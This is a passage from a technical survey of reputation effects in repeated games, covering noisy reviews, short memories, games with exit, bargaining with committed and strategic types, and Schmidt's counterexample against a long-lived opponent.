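Noise lowers the floor, but it also lowers what the firm could earn without a reputation. Suppose everyone knows that the firm is normal, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of a good review after high and low effort. Shirking saves the firm one unit today, so it works hard only if a good review brings a large enough improvement in its future payoff. Let $\bar v$ be its best equilibrium payoff. A good review can't lead to more than $\bar v$, so the incentive has to come from a loss after a bad review, and hard-working firms get bad reviews with probability $1-p$. The smallest loss that makes the firm work gives

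$$\bar v\;\le\;2-\frac{1-p}{p-q},$$

or 1 if that is larger. With $p=2/3$ and $q=1/3$ the limit is 1, and Mailath and Samuelson report that the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every period. At a discount factor of 0.999, a one-in-a-hundred chance of commitment thus raises the firm's payoff from 1 to at least 1.84.

Like the counting argument, the entropy argument gives an upper bound when applied to the normal type's behaviour. If the firm is normal with probability 0.99, customers' errors in predicting the normal firm's behaviour add up to at most $\ln(1/0.99)$, about 0.01. Customers choose c only if they expect high effort with probability at least one half. Because their errors are so small, the firm can't work much less than they expect. If customers see effort, the firm's payoff at a discount factor of 0.99 is at most about 2.51. Manea's upper limit of 2 applied only to equilibria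 in which the normal firm doesn't randomise.

### Reputations that pay and then vanish

In joint work with Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that noisy observation makes reputations temporary. If the firm is normal, customers eventually become certain of it, in every Nash equilibrium and at any fixed discount factor. The result needs four conditions:

- Every signal is possible when the firm plays the commitment action.
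- Each side could work out the other's action from a long enough record of signals.
- Customers have a single best reply to the commitment action.
- The commitment action is not the firm's own best reply to that reply.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the firm is normal, yet customers' belief in the hard-working type settles above zero. After a very long record of reviews, customers could tell the two types apart unless the normal firm had come to behave like the hard-working one. They must therefore expect high effort in every later period and choose c whatever the latest reviews are. The firm can infer that bad reviews have no consequences, so it gains by shirking. But then it doesn't behave like the hard-working type, which is a contradiction.

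The result on temporary reputations doesn't contradict the payoff bound, because the two results take limits in a different order. The payoff bound concerns the expected payoff at the start, for a firm that is patient enough given the prior. The result on temporary reputations holds the discount factor fixed and concerns the distant future, which has almost no weight in that expected payoff. In the review example, with a discount factor of 0.999, the floor stays above 1 until the belief in the hard-working type falls below about $5\times10^{-13}$. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which the firm's payoff at the start is above 1.75, but with probability close to 1 it ends up shirking forever while customers choose s.

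A reputation can last forever if customers see effort directly, as in Mailath's equilibrium where both types always work hard. When customers see effort imperfectly, the firm has a reason to shirk occasionally, since they can't be sure that a bad review means low effort, but the shirking slowly reveals the firm's type. Mailath and Samuelson argue that the long run matters even though patient players give it little weight, because an economist studying a market often doesn't know how old it is.

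### The purchase game

The theorem requires signals about the firm's effort to keep arriving, whatever customers do. Example 4 of Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 paper shows what happens when they can stop. A customer decides whether to buy. If he doesn't, both sides get 0. If he does, the firm chooses high effort, which gives each side 1, or low effort, which gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. The customer buys only if he expects high effort with probability at least one half. The firm's commitment payoff is 1.

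Suppose the prior probability of the hard-working type is below one half, no customer ever buys, and the normal firm would shirk if one did. Each customer is then right not to buy, and later customers learn nothing from him. The normal firm earns 0 at any discount factor, because it never has the chance to work hard. Mailath and Samuelson note that an equilibrium with this payoff exists even if play must also be optimal after an unexpected purchase.

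High effort is not statistically identified here, because when a customer stays away, the record is the same whether or not the firm would have worked hard. If the firm chose its effort in every period and later customers could see it, the counting argument would apply. With a prior of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the firm would then be guaranteed a payoff of about 0.94.

### Short memories

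In the proofs in both their papers, Fudenberg and Levine assume that each customer sees everything earlier customers saw. Pei (2023) dropped this assumption in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*. In Pei's model, each customer sees only how often the seller took each action in the last $K$ periods, not in what order, and doesn't know how long the seller has been in business. One commitment type always takes the highest action.

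The result depends on a condition on payoffs called monotone-supermodularity. Effort must be costly to the seller, but strictly less costly when customers trust. Trust must benefit the seller, and higher effort must make trust more attractive to customers. The product-choice game above narrowly fails this condition, because effort costs the firm one unit whatever the customer does. In Pei's version, the seller gets 1 from high effort and $1+c_T$ from low effort when customers trust, and $-c_N$ from high effort and 0 from low effort when they don't, with $c_T$ smaller than $c_N$.

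In every Nash equilibrium of this game, a sufficiently patient seller gets at least $\delta^K-(1-\delta^K)c_N$ when customers remember $K \geq 1$ periods. If $c_N$ is 1 and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.999, this bound is 0.998 for $K=1$ and 0.98 for $K=10$. How patient the seller must be depends on the prior. If customers trust whenever they expect high effort with probability at least one half, the discount factor must be at least about 0.995 when the prior is 0.01.

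The proof shows that a seller that shirks with a clean record never rebuilds that record. Rebuilding is worthwhile only if customers trust the seller more afterwards, but the seller gives up least by working when customers trust it, so a seller willing to work without trust is also willing to work with it. A normal seller therefore shirks with a clean record at most once in the infinite game. A customer who doesn't know the date assigns that period a tiny probability, so he expects high effort when he sees a clean record.

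Longer memories can even hurt customers. A customer who sees one lapse in the last hundred periods knows that the seller is normal, but he may keep trusting the seller because he thinks another lapse in the current period is unlikely. The seller can then shirk once every hundred periods. Pei proved that customers get close to their best possible payoff in all equilibria only if the memory length $K$ is below some cutoff.

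### Learning from other customers

*Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei 2020) shows that the seller may earn less when customers know more. In its model, each customer sees the seller's last $K$ actions, the date, and every earlier customer's purchase decision. For any $K$, if the prior probability of the commitment type is low enough, there are equilibria in which the seller, however patient, gets only its worst pure-strategy equilibrium payoff from the stage game. This holds in almost every stage game that has a pure-strategy equilibrium, including the games to which the short-memory theorem applies.

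Pei's example is a product-choice game. The seller gets 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort if the customer trusts it, and −1 and 0 if he doesn't. Let $K = 1$. Play starts in a phase without trust. In this phase, today's customer doesn't trust the seller if it chose low effort yesterday, and trusts it with a small probability $r$ if it chose high effort. Once one customer has trusted the seller, all later customers do too.

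To keep the seller willing to work hard now and then, $r$ only needs to offset one period's effort. A period of effort without trust lowers the seller's discounted payoff by $1-\delta$, and the trusting phase is worth 2, so $r$ is about $(1-\delta)/2$. The expected wait for trust is therefore about 200 periods at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 2,000 at 0.999. The wait grows in proportion to $1/(1-\delta)$, so it matters however patient the seller is. If the seller works hard from the start, about two-thirds of the discounted weight falls before trust begins, and its average payoff is $-1\times\tfrac23+2\times\tfrac13=0$.

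The entropy argument fails here because customers forget the seller's early effort. Purchases give later customers some information about that effort, but this information shrinks towards zero as the seller becomes more patient.

Pei also found a condition that restores the guarantee. Suppose the seller has two actions and each customer receives a private signal of the seller's current action. A patient seller secures the commitment payoff in all equilibria if and only if some signal can occur only when the seller takes the commitment action. A regulator could provide such a signal by inspecting a small share of products and certifying the good ones, as long as sellers can't forge the certificate. It isn't enough to tell customers only which inspected products are bad.

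### Customers who need to know more than the action

As the restaurant example showed, observing actions perfectly may not be enough if customers also care about something only the firm knows. Pei (2021) found a further difficulty in *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, which arises when the commitment type randomises.

In Pei's example, a firm knows which of three states it is in. In the good state, customers want the good product if the firm works hard. In each of the two bad states, they want a different mediocre product. The commitment type exists only in the good state and nearly always works hard, but occasionally makes an intermediate effort. A normal firm in either bad state is three times as likely as the commitment type.

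In one equilibrium, a normal firm in the first bad state works hard in the opening period, and a normal firm in the second makes the intermediate effort. Customers then think the first bad state more likely if they see high effort and the second more likely if they see intermediate effort. Low effort proves that the firm isn't committed. Customers don't buy the good product whatever a normal firm in the good state does, and that firm earns 1/2 at any discount factor. If the commitment type always worked hard, that firm would be sure to earn about 1 when patient.

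The guarantee holds for every prior if customers' best reply to the commitment action is the same in all states. Otherwise it depends on how likely each normal type is relative to the commitment type, and a mixed commitment action needs more favourable odds than a pure one. This is because copying a pure commitment action never makes a normal type more likely relative to the commitment type, whereas with a mixed one, any action the firm takes may make some normal type relatively more likely.

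### Games that can end early

A firm also needs to survive long enough to benefit from its reputation. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, the players' actions determine the probability that the game ends after each period. The informed player doesn't discount, so the risk of exit is her only reason to prefer early payoffs.

In the paper's chain-store game, an incumbent gets 2 if the entrant stays out, 1 if the incumbent gives way to entry, and 0 if it fights. It collects these payoffs only if it survives the period. Suppose it survives with probability 0.99 if nobody enters and 0.001 if somebody does, whether or not it fights. Deterring every entrant is then worth $0.99\times2/0.01=198$ to the incumbent.

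Suppose the first entrant comes in, expecting a normal incumbent to give way. If the incumbent gives way and survives, later entrants stay out because they expect it to fight from then on. It does fight from then on, because otherwise all later entrants would come in. Giving way is worth $0.001\times(1+198)=0.199$ to the incumbent. Fighting is worth at most $0.001\times198=0.198$, even if it convinces every later entrant that the incumbent is committed. The normal incumbent therefore gives way and gets about 0.2 instead of 198.

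More generally, the paper proves that for any payoffs with a commitment worth having, some survival probabilities allow both a very high equilibrium payoff when the informed player's type is known and an equilibrium payoff close to zero when there is a small chance of commitment.

The guarantee holds again under two conditions. First, taking the commitment action now and earning the commitment payoff afterwards must be worth more than taking the best short-run action now and earning the stage-game equilibrium payoff afterwards, when both are weighted by the chance of survival. Second, opponents must behave identically whenever they hold the same belief about her type, which restricts attention to Markov equilibria. In the example, the second condition removes the reward for giving way, because entrants who know that the incumbent is normal then always enter. Giving way is therefore worth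 only about 0.001, and the incumbent fights.

### Outside news and mistaken beliefs

Customers may also learn about the firm from news that it can't influence. Mailath and Samuelson describe a case where customers see effort directly, and a public signal in each period also points to the firm's true type with probability $1-\alpha$ and to the wrong type with probability $\alpha$. If the firm is normal, customers will eventually learn this from the news. But whenever they don't expect high effort from a normal firm, seeing high effort still sharply raises their belief that the firm is the hard-working type.

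The proof adds the term $t\ell$ to the entropy argument, so the total error over $t$ periods is at most $\ln(1/\mu^*)+t\ell$, where $\ell=(1-2\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ is the information in one period's news. As the firm becomes very patient, its floor tends to $\max\{0,\,2(1-\ell/\ln 2)\}$. This limit is about 1.77 when the news is right 60% of the time, and there is no useful floor when the news is right more than about 78% of the time.

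Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, studies customers who are slightly wrong about what commitment looks like. In the review example, high effort earns a good review two times in three. Suppose customers believe that the hard-working type gets good reviews 68% of the time, perhaps because they expect a committed firm to be unusually careful. No firm can sustain 68%, so in the long run even a firm that always works hard looks more like a normal firm working hard than like the committed type. Vong proves that, however small the mistake is, a patient normal firm then earns no more than the most it could earn if everyone knew it was normal, which is 1 in this example.

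The firm's pure and mixed actions can produce a certain set of signal distributions. According to the theorem, reputation effects collapse if the distribution that customers expect from the commitment type is outside this set. If it is inside, the firm can build a reputation for whichever action would produce it. For example, suppose the commitment type works hard 60% of the time and customers overestimate its rate of good reviews by two percentage points. They then expect the reviews that a firm working hard 66% of the time would produce, and the firm can secure a payoff of about 2.34 instead of 2.4.

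However, the theorem is hard to reconcile with the entropy argument. Expecting 68% when the truth is 2/3 adds an error of only about 0.0004 per period. If the firm always works hard, the same steps that give the bound with outside news show that the customers' total error over $t$ periods is at most $\ln(1/\mu^*)+0.0004\,t$. A very patient firm then earns at least $2(1-0.0004/0.057)$, or about 1.99, in every Nash equilibrium, which can't be true if its payoff is at most 1.

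The last step of Vong's proof is doubtful. Vong first shows that customers soon become almost certain that the firm is normal, which seems right, and then infers that the firm can earn no more than if they were certain. But even a very small belief in the commitment type rises and falls with each review, and these movements can give the firm a reason to work hard, as they do in the equilibria where a reputation benefits the firm and then vanishes. If the entropy calculation is correct, small mistakes cost the firm only a little. In this example the floor falls to 1 only if customers expect good reviews from the hard-working type about 77% of the time.

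## Bargaining with short-lived sellers: a committed or a strategic low type

In the purchase game, later customers learn nothing when a customer stays away. Bargaining over a price has the same order of moves, with the uninformed player going first. The seller names a price, and the buyer's answer shows whether she will pay it, but not how she would have answered a lower one. Fudenberg and Levine noted that their 1989 bound needs modifying in games like this, because different strategies of the informed player can look the same to her opponents. In the example below, the buyer's payoff still has a lower bound if the type she copies is committed, but she can lose that bound entirely if the type is strategic.

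### The price-offer game

In each period a new seller, who can supply one unit of a good at no cost, names a price between 0 and 2. One long-run buyer accepts or refuses. If she accepts a price $x$, the seller gets $x$ and she gets her valuation minus $x$. If she refuses, both get 0. Later sellers see all earlier prices and answers. The buyer's valuation is 2 if she is the high type and 1 if she is the low type. It never changes, and only she knows it. The high type is the normal type, and the bounds apply to her payoff.

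This game, the two counts and the equilibrium with a strategic low type are worked examples, not published results. The closest published analysis is Lee and Liu (2013), *Supplement to "Gambling Reputation"*.

Suppose first that everyone knows the buyer is the high type. In one equilibrium, every seller asks 2 and she accepts, so she earns 0. In another, every seller asks 0, and she refuses any positive price because accepting one would make all later sellers ask 2. Refusing is worth $2\delta$ to her, while accepting a price $x$ is worth $(1-\delta)(2-x)$, which is at most $2\delta$ if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Her payoff can therefore be as low as 0 or as high as 2, however patient she is.

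### A committed low type

Now suppose the buyer is a committed low type with probability 0.1. This type accepts a price if and only if it is at most 1, whatever has happened before. A seller who is sure the buyer will behave this way asks exactly 1. A high type who copies this behaviour earns 1 in each period when the seller asks 1, and 0 when the seller asks more, because she refuses. Her payoff from copying therefore depends on how often sellers ask more than 1.

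Suppose the high type would also accept a price of 1 for certain. Every seller can then earn 1 for certain, so he asks more only if he expects to earn at least 1. Since no price exceeds 2, he must think the buyer will accept with probability at least 1/2. The committed low type never accepts a price above 1. A refusal therefore has probability at most 1/2, and by Bayes' rule it at least doubles the belief in the low type. Three refusals raise this belief from 0.1 to at least 0.8, and a fourth is impossible because it would raise the belief above 1. The high type can thus guarantee herself $\delta^3$, or about 0.97 at a discount factor of 0.99, by copying the low type.

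But the high type might refuse a price of 1. This would prove that she is the high type, since the low type always accepts 1. Once sellers know her type, one of the possible equilibria gives her the good for free, and she may prefer the prospect of reaching it to buying at 1.

In that case a seller who asks 1 can count only on the low type. Let $\mu$ be his belief in that type, and let $a$ be the probability that the buyer accepts the price he actually asks. Asking 1 earns him at least $\mu$, and asking more earns him at most $2a$, so he asks more than 1 only if $a\ge\mu/2$. After a refusal the new belief is

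$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{1-a}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu}{1-\mu/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\mu'}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\mu}-\frac12 .$$

Each refusal lowers $1/\mu$ by at least 0.5. Since $1/\mu$ starts at 10 and can't fall below 1, there are at most 18 refusals. The high type's payoff floor is therefore $\delta^{18}$, or about 0.83 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The second count holds in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types are possible, because it depends only on the prior probability of the committed type. The first also holds if sellers' prices depend only on their current belief about the buyer's type. Sellers who know she is the high type then always ask 2, so refusing a price of 1 would earn her nothing today or later, while accepting it earns her 1 today.

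The two counts differ much more when the committed type is rarer.

| Prior of the committed low type | Refusals if both types accept 1 | Floor at $\delta=0.99$ | Floor at $\delta=0.999$ | Refusals if only the low type surely accepts 1 | Floor at $\delta=0.99$ | Floor at $\delta=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 18 | 0.835 | 0.982 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.941 | 0.994 | 198 | 0.137 | 0.820 |
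| 0.001 | 9 | 0.914 | 0.991 | 1,998 | 0.000 | 0.135 |

The first count grows with the logarithm of $1/\mu$, as in the 1989 theorem, but the second grows in proportion to $1/\mu$. The second is only an upper limit, and there may be no equilibrium with that many refusals.

Learning continues here, unlike in the purchase game, because a seller who asks 2 risks losing a possible sale at 1. That makes sense only if he thinks the buyer is fairly likely to pay 2, so he and every later seller learn from a refusal. A customer who stays away in the purchase game takes no such risk.

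The high type would do better to commit to a lower price limit than the low type's. A buyer known to accept only prices up to 0.01 would pay 0.01. Lower limits are better still, but a limit of exactly 0 would leave sellers indifferent between asking 0 and asking a price she refuses. Lee and Liu find the same in their game, where commitments can bring the payoff arbitrarily close to its best value but none reaches it. A limit of 1 is more natural, though, for a buyer who values the good at 1.

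In Lee and Liu's game, a long-run player faces a series of opponents who demand money from it. If it refuses a demand, it pays a random amount with mean $E$, and the opponent bears a cost $c$. Later opponents see payments but not refused demands. Without private types, any average payment from $E-c$ to $E$ is possible in equilibrium when the discount factor is above 1/2. Lee and Liu then add an "insistent" type, which accepts a demand if and only if it is at most a limit between $E-c$ and $E$. By counting refusals, they show that a sufficiently patient long-run player pays on average no more than about that limit. With limits close to $E-c$, the player gains nearly all of $c$. They prove this only for equilibria in which behaviour depends on the current belief, an assumption they use to show that a refusal never harms the player's reputation.

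### A strategic low type

A strategic low type also values the good at 1 but, unlike the committed type, chooses freely. For any discount factor above 1/2, the following strategies form an equilibrium in which the high type earns 0. Play begins in a high-price phase and can move to a free phase.

- **High-price phase.** Sellers ask 2. The high type accepts 2 and the low type refuses it. Both types refuse every price strictly between 0 and 2, and both accept 0. If the buyer refuses a price strictly between 0 and 2, play moves to the free phase. After anything else, it stays in the high-price phase.
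- **Free phase.** Sellers ask 0. Both types accept 0 and refuse every positive price. If the buyer accepts a positive price, play returns to the high-price phase. Otherwise it stays in the free phase.

Both buyer types earn 0 from the high-price phase. In the free phase, the high type earns 2 per period and the low type earns 1. The table compares the discounted average payoffs of refusing and accepting.

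| Price and phase | High type refuses | High type accepts | Low type refuses | Low type accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, high-price phase | 0 | 0 | 0 | $-(1-\delta)$ |
| $x$ between 0 and 2, either phase | $2\delta$ | $(1-\delta)(2-x)$ | $\delta$ | $(1-\delta)(1-x)$ |
| 2, free phase | $2\delta$ | 0 | $\delta$ | $-(1-\delta)$ |
| 0, free phase | $2\delta$ | 2 | $\delta$ | 1 |
| 0, high-price phase | 0 | $2(1-\delta)$ | 0 | $1-\delta$ |

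The second row is the hardest to satisfy. A very low price tempts both types most, and as $x$ approaches 0 both comparisons reduce to $\delta\ge1-\delta$. Both types therefore refuse whenever the discount factor is above 1/2.

A seller in the high-price phase who asks 2 earns 2 if he meets the high type, and he earns nothing if he asks any other price. A seller in the free phase earns nothing at any price, so asking 0 is optimal. Both choices are optimal whatever the seller believes about the buyer, so restricting beliefs further would not rule out this equilibrium.

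The high type can still copy the low type by refusing 2. In this equilibrium, a single refusal convinces every later seller that she is the low type. But they keep asking 2, because they expect the low type to refuse any lower positive price too, so the high type gains nothing from her perfect reputation for a low valuation. The prior doesn't matter, so the first seller asks 2 even if the buyer is the low type with probability 0.99. If the low type were committed, he would ask 1 at that prior.

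The reward can be a price of 0.1 instead of 0, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on sellers who give the good away because they can't earn anything else. Sellers in the reward phase then strictly prefer to ask 0.1, and the buyer still refuses all lower offers in the high-price phase if the discount factor is above about 0.53. Some indifference remains, since a seller who knows that he faces the low type in the high-price phase earns nothing at any price.

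The equilibrium also needs an infinite horizon, because nobody can reward a refusal made in a known last period. Schmidt's *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993) shows, for a seller with private costs, that a finite horizon can make reputation effective even when every type is strategic. Requiring prices to depend only on beliefs about the buyer's type also excludes the equilibrium, in which a refusal can change the price without changing any belief. But a floor that needs this restriction does not hold in every Nash equilibrium.

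The two versions of the game differ in only one of the 1989 proof's four premises, that the low type's behaviour is fixed. In both, sellers see the buyer's answers, care only about their own period and face a patient buyer. A committed buyer gains only from following her rule, so no promise about later prices can change what she does. A strategic buyer who values the good at 1 earns more when prices are lower, so sellers' later behaviour can give her a reason to refuse a price of 0.5 today.

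A small chance that the buyer is a committed low type is enough to restore the lower bound on the high type's payoff. Suppose the buyer is the high type with probability 0.8, a strategic low type with probability 0.19 and a committed low type with probability 0.01. The second count then applies with a prior of 0.01, and it guarantees the high type at least 0.82 at a discount factor of 0.999 but only about 0.14 at 0.99.

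### When a refusal brings news

A refusal may also have consequences that reveal the informed player's type. In *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2013), the long-run player is a firm that faces a sequence of claimants, each of whom demands a settlement. If the firm refuses, the claimant bears a cost $c$ and a court awards a random amount, whose distribution depends on the firm's type. A good type expects to pay $E_G$ and a bad type expects to pay $E_B$, which is higher by more than $c$. Neither type is committed to a strategy. Later claimants see settlements and awards, but not the demands that the firm refused.

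Lee and Liu consider only equilibria in which behaviour depends solely on the belief that the firm is the good type, and in which the firm never pays more when that belief is higher. If the firm is patient enough, all of these equilibria have two threshold beliefs.

Above the upper threshold, claimants ask for $E_G$ and both types pay it. Each claimant compares this sure amount with an expected $pE_G+(1-p)E_B-c$ in court, where $p$ is his belief in the good type. The two are equal at

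$$p^{**}=1-\frac{c}{E_B-E_G}.$$

Between the thresholds, the firm refuses every demand, and only the awards change the belief. Below the lower threshold, the claimant sometimes asks for $E_B-c$. A bad firm that accepts reveals its type and pays $E_B$ in every later period, so its average payment is $E_B-(1-\delta)c$. It is indifferent between accepting and refusing in the hope of favourable awards.

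In Lee and Liu's numerical example, awards are 0, 2 or 4. The good type faces them with probabilities 10/27, 9/27 and 8/27, and the bad type with the same probabilities in reverse order, so the expected award is about 1.85 for the good type and 2.15 for the bad type. With $c=0.1$, the upper threshold is 0.6625. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bad firm pays about 2.15 per period when the belief is below the lower threshold and about 1.85 when it is above the upper one. Claimants can demand any amount, but in equilibrium the firm accepts only two demands, about 1.85 and about 2.05.

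As the firm becomes more patient, the lower threshold falls to zero, so even a bad firm with a poor reputation keeps going to court. Its chance of success stays limited because court awards are informative. If the firm is bad, the odds on the good type, $p/(1-p)$, stay the same on average from one award to the next. With a prior of 0.1, they start at about 0.11 and must reach about 1.96 for the firm to succeed. Because the odds stay the same on average, the probability of this is at most $0.11/1.96$, about 5.7%. It is at least about 4.5%, since the odds can overshoot the target by at most a quarter. In the limit of extreme patience, the bad firm's payment is the average of 1.85 and 2.15, weighted by these chances, or about 2.13. With a prior of one half, the chance of success is between 41% and 51%.

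By contrast, a patient high type in the price-offer game who copies a committed low type with a prior of 0.1 gets nearly the full commitment payoff. Lee and Liu attribute the low value of reputation in their model to the informative outside option. They support this with a version that has an insistent type, where reputation is worth up to $c$. In the main model, a bad firm with a poor reputation gains only $(1-\delta)c$. However, the insistent-type version both makes the awards uninformative and replaces a strategic type with a committed one. Their explanation is still plausible because, in the equilibria they study, the good type refuses every demand above $E_G$ and accepts every demand below it, almost as if it were committed.

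Their restriction on equilibria matters more. Lee and Liu also construct equilibria in which the good type is willing to pay different amounts at different beliefs. In these equilibria, the payments of both types rise and fall as the firm's reputation improves. If behaviour can depend on more than beliefs, a firm known to be bad may pay anything from $E_B-c$ to $E_B$. Their argument uses the same kind of threat as the price-offer game and also needs a discount factor above 1/2.

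Lee and Liu illustrate the model with the pharmaceutical company Merck. In 2005, Merck lost the first case in a wave of lawsuits, and the verdict was $253 million. For two more years it refused to settle and won most of the trials, then settled another 27,000 cases for $4.85 billion, far less than experts had predicted. This is consistent with a firm gambling on its reputation, though a firm that was confident of winning would have done the same.

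The limit above assumes that many awards arrive before discounting matters. Lee and Liu also study a version in which periods become shorter while each award becomes smaller and less informative, so building a reputation takes real time. In their example, the upper threshold is 0.8, and a bad firm with a prior of one half reaches it with probability 1/4. At an interest rate of 5%, discounting for the time this takes lowers the effective weight on success to about 0.14.

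### Reputation when every type is strategic

When the low type is strategic rather than committed, reputation no longer guarantees the high type a minimum payoff in the price-offer game. She may still benefit from a reputation in some equilibria. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) works out how much an informed player can gain when every type has a reason to misbehave.

The stage game resembles the purchase game, and again both sides get 0 without a purchase. Only the patient seller now knows her cost of high effort, $\theta$. If the customer buys, she gets 1 from low effort and $1-\theta$ from high effort. The customer buys only if he expects high effort with probability at least $\gamma^*$. All possible costs are positive, so after a purchase every type earns more in the stage game from low effort.

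Let $\theta_1$ be the lowest possible cost. Pei proves that the highest equilibrium payoff of a very patient seller with cost $\theta$ is

$$(1-\gamma^*\theta)\,\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\gamma^*\theta_1}.$$

The first factor is what the seller would earn by committing to high effort with probability $\gamma^*$. The second is below 1 and depends on the lowest possible cost, but not on how likely that cost is.

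Suppose $\gamma^*$ is one half and the cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. If customers know that the cost is 0.6, the seller can earn at most 0.4, while with commitment she would earn 0.7. When her cost is private, her best equilibrium payoff is about 0.62. The seller with a cost of 0.2 can't earn more than 0.8, the same as if customers knew her cost, because there is no lower-cost type for her to copy.

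This limit on the low-cost seller's payoff also limits the high-cost seller's, because the low-cost seller would copy any strategy that earned her more than 0.8. The high-cost seller's best mix that avoids this has high effort in about 44% of periods, low effort in another 44%, and no purchase in the remaining 11%. It earns the high-cost seller 0.62 and would earn the low-cost seller exactly 0.8. If the lowest possible cost were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the high-cost seller could earn about 0.69, close to her commitment payoff.

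This payoff is hard to reach because the high-cost seller must shirk many times without giving away her type. In Pei's equilibrium, both types usually randomise, and the low-cost type works hard somewhat more often. High effort raises the seller's reputation slightly and low effort lowers it slightly, so a seller who has shirked can rebuild it. Customers eventually stop learning, and a seller who has shirked too often by then can no longer profit from their uncertainty.

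Pei also proves that in equilibria close to the best one, no type uses the same action or the same lottery in every period. So a strategic type, even one whose cost of effort is very low or zero, does not behave like the mixed commitment types in the 1992 theorem, which use the same lottery in every period.

These results concern the most that the seller can earn. The least is 0, as *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020), an earlier version, makes explicit. Commitment types would not raise this minimum, for the same reason as in the purchase game. In the price-offer game, by contrast, a committed type guarantees the informed player something, while a strategic one may not.

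### Types between committed and strategic

Some types are committed in only part of their behavior. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), a firm announces its intended action before each customer chooses. An honest type chooses its announcements strategically but always keeps its word, while an opportunistic type can lie. Later customers see whether the firm kept its word.

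Honesty alone doesn't guarantee a good payoff. In one equilibrium of the product-choice example, the honest and opportunistic types both always announce low effort, deliver it and earn 0. If a firm announced high effort, customers would conclude that it was opportunistic, so an honest firm has no reason to announce it. As in the price-offer game, copying the good type, here the honest one, doesn't help, because that type also chooses low effort in this equilibrium.

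The guarantee holds again if the firm occasionally has no choice of effort. Suppose that in each period there is a 1% chance that only high effort is possible and a 1% chance that only low effort is. An honest firm then sometimes has to announce high effort, so the announcement can't ruin its credibility. This small chance of having no choice secures the guarantee, as fixed behaviour does in the 1989 theorem. In the example, high effort is worth promising in only some periods. If these are half of all periods, pure commitments could earn the firm at most 0.5 on average, and a patient firm of either type is guaranteed at least about 0.46.

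Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, ask whether committed types could be ordinary players with unusual beliefs. They prove that for any fixed plan in a finitely repeated game, there is a type who maximises the sum of ordinary stage-game payoffs and can reasonably only follow that plan. Replacing the committed types with such types leaves the normal type's strategic situation unchanged. This weakens the objection that reputation results depend on irrational players.

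However, their construction needs players who are unsure of their own payoffs, and Weinstein and Yildiz leave open how much of it still works if players know their payoffs. It also needs payoffs that differ enough from the normal ones. If the stage game can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions, and all possible payoffs are close to the original ones, the only sequential equilibrium repeats the stage-game solution in every period. The result therefore does not cover a buyer who knows that the good is worth 1 to her, and her valuation alone does not commit her to accepting a price of 1.

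## A forward-looking but less patient uninformed player

Every opponent so far has cared only about his own period. Now suppose that a single uninformed player stays for the whole game. His discount factor $\delta_2$ is positive but smaller than the informed player's, $\delta_1$, and both players see all past actions. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) interpret the unequal discount factors as representing an informed player who meets many identical opponents in rotation. If a monopolist with a discount factor of 0.9999 faces 100 entrants who take turns, each entrant gives his next turn a weight of $0.9999^{100}$, or about 0.99.

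The counting lemma still holds, so an informed player who always takes the commitment action $a_1^*$ can surprise her opponent only a limited number of times. Pei (2021), in *Lecture 6*, points out that the 1989 proof fails at the next step, which requires an opponent who expects $a_1^*$ to play a best reply to it. A long-lived opponent may expect $a_1^*$ and still not play a best reply, any number of times, because he hopes for a later reward or fears a punishment.

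### Hope of a reward

In the chain-store game with $b=1/2$, a short-lived entrant comes in only if he thinks the probability of a fight is at most one half. A long-lived entrant may believe that a monopolist that gives way once will do so forever. Entering then either earns him 1/2 in every period or loses him 1/2 once, so he comes in if the probability of a fight is at most $1/(2-\delta_2)$. At $\delta_2=0.99$ this is about 0.99, so he will test the monopolist even when he is almost certain of a fight.

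A fight that a long-lived entrant thought 99% likely raises his belief in the committed type by only about 1%. If that belief starts at 0.1, he can be willing to enter up to 231 times, compared with 3 times when entrants are short-lived. The number is still finite, because he enters only if the chance of success is high enough, and each fight raises his belief in the committed type.

### Schmidt's counterexample

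Schmidt uses a game where both players want the same outcome to show that fear of punishment can keep an opponent from ever playing his best reply. The normal type's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The commitment action is U, and the commitment payoff is 10. The informed player is normal with probability 0.8, committed to U with probability 0.1, and "indifferent" with probability 0.1. The indifferent type gets the same payoff whatever anyone does, so any strategy is optimal for her.

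In Schmidt's equilibrium, all three types play U in every period. The uninformed player plays L for 19 periods, then R once, and repeats the cycle. If he ever plays L when the cycle calls for R, he plays L again in the next period to see how she responds. The normal and committed types respond with U, and he then plays L forever. The indifferent type responds with D, and the two sides then play D and R forever, as they also do if the informed player chooses D without provocation.

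A very patient normal type therefore earns 9.5 instead of 10. She cannot do better, because she can send a message only by playing D, which proves that she is not committed and leaves her with 1 in every later period.

If her opponent plays L in a period when he is supposed to play R, he gains 10 at once. From then on he gets 10 per period with probability 0.9 and only about 1 with probability 0.1. If he is patient, deviating is therefore worth about 9.1 on average, while staying with the cycle is worth almost 9.5. At $\delta_2=0.99$, the exact values are 9.11 for deviating and 9.45 for staying. Schmidt's strategies form an equilibrium whenever $\delta_2$ is above 0.95 and $\delta_1$ is above 0.75.

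The uninformed player expects U with certainty in every period, so the surprises that the counting lemma limits never occur. Yet in one period out of every twenty, forever, he does not play a best reply to U.

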